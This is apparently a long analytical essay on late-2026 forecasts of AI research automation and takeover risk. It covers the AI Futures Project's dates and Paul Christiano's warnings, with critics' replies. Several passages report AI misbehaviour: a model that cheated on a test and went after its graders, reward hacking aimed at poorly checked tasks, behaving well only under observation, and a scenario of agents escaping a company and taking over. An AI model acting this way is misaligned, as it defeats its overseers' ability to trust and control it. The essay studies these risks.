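Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this grading is much too generous. He compared the scenario's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's figure was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from a mistake the forecasters had already admitted. The curve they first published was steeper than the one their 2025 model produced, and by their count progress had reached 66% of the published curve's pace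 and 104% of a central curve's. But Naam's main point is that a company's own research is much messier than benchmark problems, so benchmark horizons could keep growing on schedule while an SAR remained some way off.

Most other forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a little. The AI Futures Project's scenario looks respectable by comparison, since progress ran at 65–90% of the speed it predicted.

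### How the model reached its August dates

The AI Futures Model simulates recursive self-improvement. Its inputs are estimates of the growth of compute and staff, the share of coding that AI can do at each capability level, and the quality of AI's research judgement. The authors don't know most of these values, so they give each one a range, and the model samples from these ranges to simulate many futures. The spread of dates across those futures is the forecast, which each author then adjusts by hand.

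The system depends on how capable an AI must be to count as an AC. Time horizons had been an unreliable way to decide this, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon is enough. In August the group added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

The uplift method has a simple version that fits in one line:

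uplift − 1 = (uplift today − 1) × 2^(months from now / doubling time)

The formula subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means no help. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20x. After subtracting one, uplift has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates put the arrival of an AC in May 2028.

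Kokotajlo's doubling time was partly a compromise. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong AI model, but he chose a longer figure out of respect for colleagues who sensed slower growth. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have put the date in November 2027. The full forecasting model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, gave him about December 2027. He then moved the date a month earlier because of how the scenario was holding up against events.

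Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, because he had guessed the inputs separately without working out what they would imply. This agreement is some evidence that the forecast is robust, though the group conceded that it might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift figures.

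Both of his co-authors adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, as he had done with the previous model, and he thinks events have proved him right. Halstead lowered the model's 70% probability of an AC by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident.

### From METR's doubling to 1.7x

Eleven weeks after those forecasts, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level.

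The answer is 1.7x after rounding, because METR's main analysis gave 1.9x and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. It would be 1.8x if the analysis had given 2x. Multiplying the causes instead of adding them also gives about 1.7x, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

The rounding affects the result much less than the inputs do. With AI's share fixed at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x for the overall pace gives a result of 1.2x to 2.6x. If AI's share is the 44% that Tadepalli calculated, the result is 1.4x.

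Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the group's own model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 at less than 4%. In a version of the model tuned to reproduce the rough trend of *AI 2027*, the pace reaches 1.7x only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网. That difference is the basis for the claim that reality is now five months ahead of the scenario.

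Twelve weeks earlier, in August, the same people had estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The two claims can both be true, because the August figure combines benchmarks, revenue, compute and other measures, while the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI development. But in August reality was well behind the scenario on that measure, so it is odd for it to have gone from lagging to leading in under three months.

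The 1.7x pace is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's earlier estimates. In the version of Cotra's calculation that Greenblatt used, that pace requires researchers to work roughly 3.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August estimates of a 2x coding uplift and a five-month doubling time imply only about 2.5x by early November, and only for coding, where AI helps most. Either his August estimate was too low, uplift rose sharply in the autumn, or some of the speedup attributed to AI has another cause. Lifland and colleagues tried new inputs and structural changes to find what had gone wrong in their model, but reached no firm conclusion.

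### The methods and their dates

With their main model in doubt, the authors dated the SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
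| Uplift per index point | The rising effect of each capability point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A software-only explosion, taken as given | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures with a 1.7x pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Beyond coding, an SAR mainly needs research taste, the judgement a good scientist uses to choose the next experiment and interpret the result. The first method extends recent progress in a straight line to find when an AI's taste would match that of a top human team. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. This method assumes that progress continues at the faster pace seen since October 2025, with no further acceleration.

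The labour uplift method extends an exponential curve through the speed-ups that staff report, and produces the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may underestimate future uplift, which could grow faster as automation nears completion. They also think the reported speed-ups may be too high.

Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is sure they are. He calculates that a company whose researchers really worked seven times as fast with AI would rather lose 98% of them than lose the AI, and he doubts that anyone at Anthropic would agree to that. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the typical answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to have the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3x. The total benefit of AI must be larger,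 since the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI. But GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, when METR's acceleration begins, so it is a fair baseline for how much AI has added since then. If Anthropic's researchers resemble OpenAI's, AI labour explains a pace of only 1.10x to 1.12x before allowing for other factors. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be higher, but not by much.

The automation method extrapolates from an Anthropic graph of how much of the company's research AI does at various levels of independence. As with Todd's projection from the same kind of data, the data covers a short period.

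The forecasters reason that for AI to be having so large an effect now, each extra point on the Epoch index must multiply uplift, AI's usefulness to software research, by more than it used to. If, to use invented figures, a point once raised uplift by 2% and now raises it by 5%, a year's progress at the recent rate of 29 points would once have multiplied uplift by 1.8 and would now multiply it by 4.1. The method assumes that the multiplier per point keeps rising in a straight line. It gives December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate, and July if AI had little effect a year ago and the entire speed-up is recent. July comes out earlier because the same gain over a shorter time makes a steeper trend.

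### Keeping the simulated futures that fit

The filtered model keeps the old AI Futures Model and its inputs but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. In an example with made-up figures, a thousand simulated futures fall into four groups.

| Group | Number of futures | AI-driven pace, May 2026 | AI-driven pace, November 2026 | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 700 | 1.05x | 1.1x | 2031 |
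| Moderate | 265 | 1.1x | 1.3x | 2029 |
| Late and steep | 25 | 1.1x | 1.7x | March 2027 |
| Early and gradual | 10 | 1.2x | 1.7x | September 2027 |

The median date across all thousand futures is 2031. Requiring a pace of 1.7x in November leaves only 35 of them, and 25 of those belong to the steep group, so the median moves to March 2027. This shift comes from discarding the other 965 futures, with no change to the model.

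A second requirement, that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.2x in May, leaves only the ten gradual futures. The median then moves later, to September, even though the requirement means AI was helping more, and earlier.

The two groups reach the same pace in November but diverge afterward because AI's extra contribution is growing faster in the steep group. There it grows from 0.1 to 0.7 in six months, a sevenfold rise, and another sevenfold rise would bring the pace to 5.9x by May 2027. In the gradual group it grows from 0.2 to 0.7, a 3.5-fold rise, and another 3.5-fold rise would bring the pace to about 3.5x.

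This happened in the real model. Filtering on 1.7x alone gave a median of February 2027, only three months away at the time of writing. Also requiring 1.2x in May moved the dates later, because growth between the two points was slower than in most of the futures that had passed the first filter. The forecast is therefore sensitive to how much AI was contributing in May, which nobody measured well then and which is hard to reconstruct now.

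### What the authors forecast

The forecasters combined the results with their own judgement instead of adopting February 2027. They all concluded that an SAR was likely in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo shared them on X on 11 November and wrote that he felt afraid, sad and angry, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

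The TED-AI forecast is bold because it leaves little time between an SAR and TED-AI. The authors don't give a probability for an SAR in 2027, but if it is 70%, and the probability of TED-AI is 50%, the middle of their range, then TED-AI would have to arrive by the end of the year in about five of every seven cases where an SAR arrives in 2027. This assumes that TED-AI requires an SAR first. Most of the methods date the SAR to the second half of 2027, so TED-AI would often have to follow within a few months. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the entire period from full coding automation to superintelligence was about a year, and Lifland's was about two.

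Tadepalli thinks this step is the weakest point in the argument. METR's report on how AI speeds up AI research has no bearing on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at law, medicine or management. People who expect slow progress usually say it wouldn't, because data from those fields is hard to collect and good work is hard to score. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more research milestone, so evidence of faster research automatically moves its predicted date earlier. Tadepalli is undecided about whether the bottleneck is real, but he is right that people who already believed in it had no reason to change their minds on 5 November.

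The 2027 forecast assumes no slowdown, which largely limits it to technical questions, where Kokotajlo's record is good. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly came true, including chatbots that turn into agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. What happens in 2027 will depend on these too, and the methods above don't help to predict them.

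### How far to trust the dates

Most of the methods give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, but they are largely not independent. The staff reports and the automation graph come from Anthropic, the faster slope comes from METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores, and the 1.7x comes from METR's reading of evidence inside Anthropic. If something unusual happened at Anthropic in late 2025, such as a catch-up in reasoning training, it would make nearly all the dates earlier. The three methods of August drew on more varied data, but they gave dates only for the AC.

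Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed, caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn of 2026. That is hard to explain if the leading companies' stronger internal models were giving them a decisive advantage in research. He admits that Google may still be behind on its internal models.

Filtering has its own problem, because it keeps only the simulated futures with extreme inputs, and the model then projects those inputs forward. This is correct if AI caused the acceleration, since the real inputs are then unusual too. But if part of the cause lies outside the model, filtering still attributes the whole acceleration to the inputs. Tadepalli points out that computing power for experiments at twice its trend level would by itself raise the pace of progress to 1.24x. A filter that must explain the whole 1.7x through AI would attribute the effect of those extra chips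 to more capable AI, which would then improve itself in every remaining simulated future.

In the median surviving future, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equalled that of a median researcher at the company. Halstead mentioned preliminary results in August from a group called P-Zero Research that fit this, with Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on research taste in tasks with verifiable answers. METR's finding that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training fits less well, although choosing good experiments and completing a training run are different skills.

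The filter also treats the 1.7x as a fact, but it is an estimate of something the model considered very unlikely. If METR would report an acceleration this large 70% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, a person who began at 4% should end at only about 23%. If the false alarm rate were 2%, they should end at 59%. These error rates are invented, and the 4% deserves less weight than this calculation gives it, because it came from a model that its own authors now believe was wrong somewhere. Still, the calculation shows how two people can read the same report and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of two or more.

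Mowshowitz shares most of the group's worries but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that people have changed their views too much because of one report, and asks whether they are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph". He adds that in an exponential process, small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates.

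The group's forecast has moved from 2027 to 2028, out to late 2029 and back again. The group addressed these changes in the subtitle of its April update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The principle is sound, because a forecaster who always revises in the same direction could predict the next revision and should make it now. Tadepalli suspects that the community around these forecasts breaks this rule by giving alarming news full weight and discounting reassuring news. The AI Futures Project's own record doesn't show that pattern, since it moved its dates much later in 2025.

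It is fairer to criticize the size of the revisions. Lifland moved his forecast by two years in twelve weeks, mostly because of one outside estimate, which suggests that the next good piece of evidence could move it just as far in either direction. The forecasters' history of revisions doesn't support treating "likely in 2027" as a settled finding.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the public can verify little of this. 凤凰网 reports their view that a published curve supports the 1.9x, but that there is much less support for the 80%, and therefore for the 1.7x. The research taste method only partly avoids the redactions. It needs only the published slope and still gives 2027, but Lifland and colleagues used the filtered model to judge which inputs for the method were plausible.

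## Paul Christiano's warning of disaster or overthrow within months

Kokotajlo's team tries to predict when AI will be able to take over AI research. Christiano's warning also covers what the resulting systems might do to the people who are supposed to be in charge of them. This is harder to predict because it depends on what goals those systems end up with and on how well companies and governments respond.

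### The three lectures in Toronto

Christiano began his first Hinton Lecture, on 9 November, by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years. According to *Driverless*, a newsletter account of the lectures (Wells, 2026), he then defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as little effect as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

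Christiano would count a takeover by this definition as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived. But he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable.

His coin-flip odds of a takeover on the most reckless path also cover those three years. He hopes governments will step in and make the real figure lower, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", but said much of the risk lies further out.

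Some coverage left out the three-year period. A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the probability is the same each year, which is consistent with the one-year figures he gave Patel a week later.

Wilkins attributed the widely shared 20% figure in the "dead or enslaved" remark to Christiano, but it comes from a post on X by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, had attributed it correctly four days before Wilkins, who cites that article but conflated the two men's remarks. Neither the figure nor the headline based on it reflects a forecast by Christiano.

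### "A reasonable chance" and one in three

The Mother Jones warning is about harm, a disaster or overthrow within six months, and includes no numerical probability. The "reasonable chance" in the Patel interview referred to a capability being reached within a year.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Christiano said it was urgent to understand whether AI that could overthrow the government is "three months or six months or 12 months" away. He said it would be "insane" if the answer were six. This passage is also about what AI could do, and Christiano presented the timing as a question that somebody ought to be answering.

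Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, is also an estimate of what AI will be able to do. A system able to overthrow the government might never do so, either because it does what its developers want or because they contain it in time.

His figures allow a rough estimate of the probability of harm, which he did not give. If the risk of takeover over the coming year is 10%, and it rises as the systems advance, less than half of it falls in the first six months, so the six-month figure would be under 5%. The risk of a mass-casualty disaster short of a takeover would add to that, and he put no number on it in November. Even so, reading "reasonable chance" as 30% or 40% probably far overstates what he believes about the next six months.

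In a footnote to his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the "meaningful risk" of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model that could produce precise estimates.

Christiano's one-year estimate probably rose from 4% over those two months, since he described recent events that had changed his view. It could have risen slightly or more than doubled, because he told Patel only that the risk looked more like 10% than 1%. In ratio terms, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so even 4% is closer to 10%.

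### The scenario, link by link

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines the takeover scenario that Christiano described to Patel. In it, a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside. Billions of highly capable copies take over infrastructure that depends on the internet, and then the government. Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, compares the start of the scenario to the Hugging Face incident "on steroids".

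Before any of this can happen, AI has to take over AI research. In September Christiano cited OpenAI's prediction that it might have the capabilities to fully automate its research within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. According to Constantin, by November he had two more pieces of evidence, METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Hopkins reports that Christiano told Anderson Cooper in a television interview that a few weeks of this work matched what human mathematicians might do in a decade. Hopkins wrote up the interview in the style of a murder mystery, so his account is more reliable for Christiano's points than for his exact words.

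The mathematics is strong evidence that AI can do original and very difficult intellectual work, and that this ability can arrive suddenly. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing a new training method takes an experiment, sometimes a large one. The claim that AI will eventually automate the research seems well supported, but the claim that it will do so within months is conjecture, as Christiano acknowledges by giving a wide range.

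Next, progress has to speed up. Christiano wrote that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Nine years of progress in half a year would be 18 times the average pace since 2017. He believes the result would be superintelligence. But he called the existing evidence "very uncertain" and said only that the feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. METR's doubling suggests that the loop has started. The slowing growth of AI revenue, which Patel raised in the interview, is evidence against that, though revenue depends on released products and so lags behind research.

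If the loop needs the full six months to produce superintelligence, AI has to automate the research by about May 2027 for superintelligence to exist by November. On that assumption, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November requires at least a one-in-three chance of automation by May. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods put the comparable milestone later in 2027. Christiano must either expect automation earlier than that, or think that the explosion could take less than six months or begin before automation is complete.

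The third link concerns the breadth of the AI's abilities. AI that improves itself inside a data centre gets most of its practice on tasks that a computer can set and score, and Christiano expects these systems to get good at building AI before they get good at other things. But he argues that a system trained entirely in a data centre could still have a mix of abilities that left humans little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This is almost entirely conjecture, because no such system exists. The best evidence for it is that language models have already picked up many skills that their developers did not specifically train them in.

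The evidence is much better for the fourth link, in which the company loses control of its agents. Christiano told Cooper that the July incident was a small version of the whole story. In his account, the model cheated on a test, concluded that it would probably be punished, and went after the machines that were grading it. Intruders he described as "extremely unsophisticated" had also recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, far enough to extract most of their algorithmic work. He used those break-ins to argue that rivals could steal the companies' secrets. They also suggest that neither company could easily contain a clever agent already inside its systems.

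Still, OpenAI caught its agents and took back control. It is conjecture that much more capable agents would attempt something similar on a larger scale without being stopped. Christiano worries that companies' methods of assessing risk are too immature for them to notice in time, and a company that relies on AI to do its research may also rely on AI to monitor the AI doing that research.

The last step in the argument concerns effects on the outside world. In his second lecture, as Gibbs reported, Christiano said that an AI working against a company or government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If the government then tried to shut the AI down, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether officials or technology companies were abusing their power. People do get confused in this way during coups and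 wars. But there is no example of an AI exploiting such confusion to defeat a state, so this step also depends on how capable the AI is.

### What the links multiply to

The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of its links, each assuming that the earlier links held. The numbers below are invented. Those in the middle column are chosen so that the first three multiply to about a third, Christiano's figure for superintelligence, and all five multiply to about 10%. The right-hand column changes only the third link.

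| Link, within one year | Chance, given the earlier links | Running product | Running product if the third link is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research early enough | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Progress speeds up sharply | 75% | 38% | 38% |
| The systems gain broad abilities | 90% | 34% | 3.8% |
| The company loses control of them | 50% | 17% | 1.9% |
| They take over outside the company | 60% | 10% | 1.1% |

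Someone who accepts every link except the third ends up near 1%, and someone who accepts the third as well ends up near 10%. Those happen to be the two figures Christiano chose between. If one link is at 10%, the total can't exceed 10%, even if all the others are certain. Improving the strongest link adds little, since moving the third from 90% to 100% only raises the total from about 10% to 11%. So it makes sense to argue about the link a person doubts most. More evidence that AI is good at coding or mathematics won't do much to persuade someone who doubts the third or the fifth.

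Multiplying probabilities like this can also give too low a result, because people may assign each link a modest probability without really imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI had just made a decade of progress in six months, a company's loss of control might be much more likely than it seems today. The table also covers only one route. A less capable system could cause a mass-casualty disaster without any of the later links, and people could deliberately hand power to AI without a struggle.

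### Grading, cheating and control

Christiano is pessimistic about the fourth link because of how companies train their agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person, program or other model grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Christiano wrote that it has long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that are merely correlated with reward. He thinks recent incidents show that the possibility is real.

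Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what they wanted. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. In a made-up example, honest work earns an average score of 0.6, successful cheating earns 1, and cheating that the grader catches earns −1. If the grader catches 10% of cheating, cheating earns 0.8 on average, so training favors it over honest work. A better grader that catches 50% lowers that average to zero, so training favors honest work instead.

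Suppose the model learns to tell which tasks the grader checks well. The grader catches 95% of cheating on half the tasks and 5% on the rest, which is still 50% overall. A model that cheats only on the poorly checked half earns 0.9 there and 0.6 elsewhere. Its average of 0.75 is again higher than it would earn by being honest on every task. The developers see less cheating and may think they have solved the problem. Each new generation of models is likely to be better at spotting the gaps, and its work will be harder for people to judge.

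Christiano told Cooper that a system caught cheating may learn that cheating is wrong, or it may learn that it has to cheat without getting caught. Either way, it behaves well whenever it expects someone to check. In his last lecture he said that models can already recognise tests and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence than they were when models couldn't tell they were being tested.

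According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He is probably thinking of the jump in capability, since he wrote in September that an intelligence explosion would make the technical problem harder and rapidly make the consequences of failure worse. Methods that developers have tested on models they can supervise would also have to work on systems too capable for them to supervise.

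"No single approach" does not rule out several approaches working together. If three methods each had a 40% chance of success and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. If they all failed for the same reason, such as models that behave well only under observation, the chance would stay at 40%. Christiano seems closer to the second view. According to Häggström, he thinks things will probably end badly unless AI systems come up with something clever that people have not thought of yet.

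The closest thing to a plan that Häggström can find at OpenAI and Anthropic is also to have AI systems do alignment research alongside capability research during the explosion, solving the problem as they go. The idea has some merit, because the AI labour that makes the explosion dangerous could also produce decades' worth of safety research. But the companies would have only months to do this, and they would have to trust AI researchers whose trustworthiness is in question, on a subject where people find it hard to recognise a good answer.

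### How far his forecasts have moved

In February 2023, Christiano (2023) introduced his research workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, as "a little bit on the crazier end". Two months later he published rough probabilities in a post called *My views on "doom"*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. He gave a further 9% chance that most humans would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, around the time powerful AI arrived. In October 2023 he told Patel that the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for capturing a star's energy, was 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He said those numbers were already some months old.

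| When | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No date | 22% |
| October 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | By 2030 | 15% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover, on the fastest path | Three years | About 50% |
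| November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | One year | About 33% |

Christiano's timeline has changed much more than his view of the danger. His earlier 15% chance by 2030 works out to a little under 3% a year over about six years, and he now gives superintelligence about a 33% chance in one year. The two events aren't identical and only the newer forecast assumes no slowing, but those differences are too small to explain a more than tenfold gap. In September he gave takeover a 15% chance within three years, still below the 22% he gave in 2023 for a much longer period. He could have kept roughly the same overall view and come to expect the danger sooner. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano describes nearly the same world he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

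By November Christiano also sounds more pessimistic. This is connected to his shorter timeline, which leaves less time to work on alignment, improve security and prepare governments.

The 2023 list also helps interpret the Mother Jones sentence. Christiano thought then that a takeover, if it happened, was about as likely as not to kill most people, and that mass death from other causes was nearly as likely as mass death from a takeover. Counting only takeovers may therefore leave out a large part of what worries him.

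His reasons for changing his view are mostly public: rapid progress in capabilities, little progress in alignment, the agent incidents, the mathematics, and METR's report, which was also the main reason for the AI Futures Project's revision. The two warnings came within a week of each other, but they are not fully independent, because both were partly reactions to the same company's estimate.

### Objections and his replies

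Perhaps the most serious objection is that an AI's skill in a data centre may not give it power in the world. An AI can practise programming millions of times and find out within seconds whether it succeeded, but nobody can practise overthrowing a government that way. Power depends on particular people, institutions and machines, and on knowledge that no one has written down. Robotics engineers call part of this problem the sim-to-real gap, meaning the drop in performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world.

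Christiano replies that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience, so it could leave the data centre ignorant of a great deal and still catch up quickly. New ministers and generals similarly learn an unfamiliar job from a small number of cases. But today's models are poor at this kind of learning. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that this limits their productivity at work, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano's reply therefore relies on an ability that the intelligence explosion itself would have to produce. The objection is much weaker if AI research can produce that ability as readily as it has improved models' mathematical ability, but the scenario would take years if models need years of contact with the world to develop it.

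People who use AI at work have a simpler objection. One of Patel's readers wrote that he uses it every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. His experience is evidence about how useful current products are, but Christiano's scenario starts with unreleased systems doing research inside a few companies, so an office worker would be among the last to notice.

Cooper raised the argument that AI is just software and that companies have every incentive to make it behave. Christiano answered that nobody knows exactly what is happening inside these systems, so calling them software offers little comfort. He added that a company that slows down for safety gets overtaken by one that doesn't. Cooper also asked about China, and Christiano granted that this is the most credible reason to keep racing. But he thinks the companies are building something an adversary could simply take, so he wants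 them to pause work on algorithms until they can protect it.

Others question his motives or his position. Dellinger points out that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits that need donations, and that urgency helps them raise money. Wilkins finds the warnings hard to reconcile with a seat on OpenAI's board, and describes Christiano as having decision-making power at a leading AI company. His power is more limited than that. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board, though he sits on the foundation's safety committee, which governs safety practices across all of OpenAI.

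Christiano has said that he joined OpenAI because it could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", though he did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to do so. Someone who believes that might reasonably want to influence the company from inside, but joining might also give it credibility it hasn't earned. Christiano seems aware of that possibility, as he asked the public to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

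## Those who think an explosion in 2027 is unlikely or the warnings misleading

Some critics of Kokotajlo and Christiano accept that an intelligence explosion is possible but think 2027 is too early to expect one. Others think the whole subject misleads people, because talk of apocalypse benefits the AI companies and hides the harm that AI already does. Better measurements of AI progress could eventually settle the disagreement about dates, but they would do little to resolve the one about whom the warnings serve.

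### Erdil and Kokotajlo on dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for later dates in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026. They mainly disagreed about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that the gap is not huge, and that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

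Erdil attributed most of the gap to the software-only explosion, by which he means one with a roughly fixed supply of real-world data and a fixed stock of chips. The feedback loop would have to run through many tenfold improvements before stopping, and might then deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is possible, but that the evidence is too thin to justify a high probability, and he put it at 10–20% over the next three years.

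The evidence is thin. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether a chip shortage would stop the loop, and got opposite answers from two ways of counting experiments. METR's doubling doesn't settle the question either, because a loop can start and then fade. In Davidson's toy model, progress accelerates as long as r, the returns to research effort, stays above 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months and r starts at 1.5, but falls by 0.1 with each further doubling because good ideas are running out. The pace of progress then peaks after about a year at 2.2 times its starting level, and by the eleventh doubling it is slower than at the start. If r had stayed at 1.5, the pace would have reached eight times its starting level by the tenth doubling and would still be rising.

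The two runs are almost impossible to tell apart for the first seven months. Even the run that fizzles makes software about a thousand times as efficient in nineteen months, so a failed explosion could still be startling to live through.

Kokotajlo's case has two steps. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then more likely than not accelerate a lot, though he admits some uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he gives a 75% chance to automation early enough and a 70% chance to a large enough acceleration after it, which multiply to about 53%. Someone who agreed on the 75% but put the second figure at 27% would get 20%. The whole gap between the two men could therefore come from different estimates of the second probability, which nobody has measured.

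They also disagree about data. Today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress speeds up, leaving AI that can learn from all sorts of experience. This argument will mostly persuade people who already expect the speed-up, which Erdil doubts.

Some separate evidence supports Kokotajlo's view. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The public datasets had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and to generate synthetic text, and neither job requires expertise outside machine learning. An AI that can do AI research could presumably do both, so a fixed supply of real-world data may matter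 less than it seems. But the study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether an AI could learn to run a hospital ward without data from hospital wards.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which seems late given his 20% before 2029. A 20% chance by the end of 2028 is about 10% a year, but after that the chance has to average only about 4% a year to reach 50% by 2040. The two figures are for different events, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that Erdil considers the next two years unusually risky and expects a long wait if an explosion doesn't come fairly soon. This may be because, without the feedback loop, progress would depend on slower things such as new chips and experience in real jobs.

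His forecasts have also changed. In 2025 he told Patel that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. If "full automation" includes physical work, it is harder to achieve than that, so his view has shifted by more than the five years between the two dates.

### Their predictions for 2027

Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store. He also expects AI to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Patel loosely summarizes Kokotajlo's prediction as superintelligence.

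Erdil's predictions are ambitious for a sceptic. The games are a good test because Steam sells thousands of them, with different rules and controls, and no developer could prepare a model for each one. An AI that beat them all would have to learn from unfamiliar experience, which is the ability that Kokotajlo expects the explosion to provide. If AI can do this by the end of 2027, both men will have been right about it, so the result will be little help in judging which of them is right about the explosion. Failure would count more against Kokotajlo's forecast, because a superintelligence should be able to beat these games.

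A year without full automation of AI research would be only mild evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, because he gives such automation little better than even odds. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether it had happened.

### Between 20% and "likely"

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks anyone who gives superintelligence no meaningful chance in 2027 is making a clear mistake, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline rather than a possibility. He advises against plans that assume there is more time, and against plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback.

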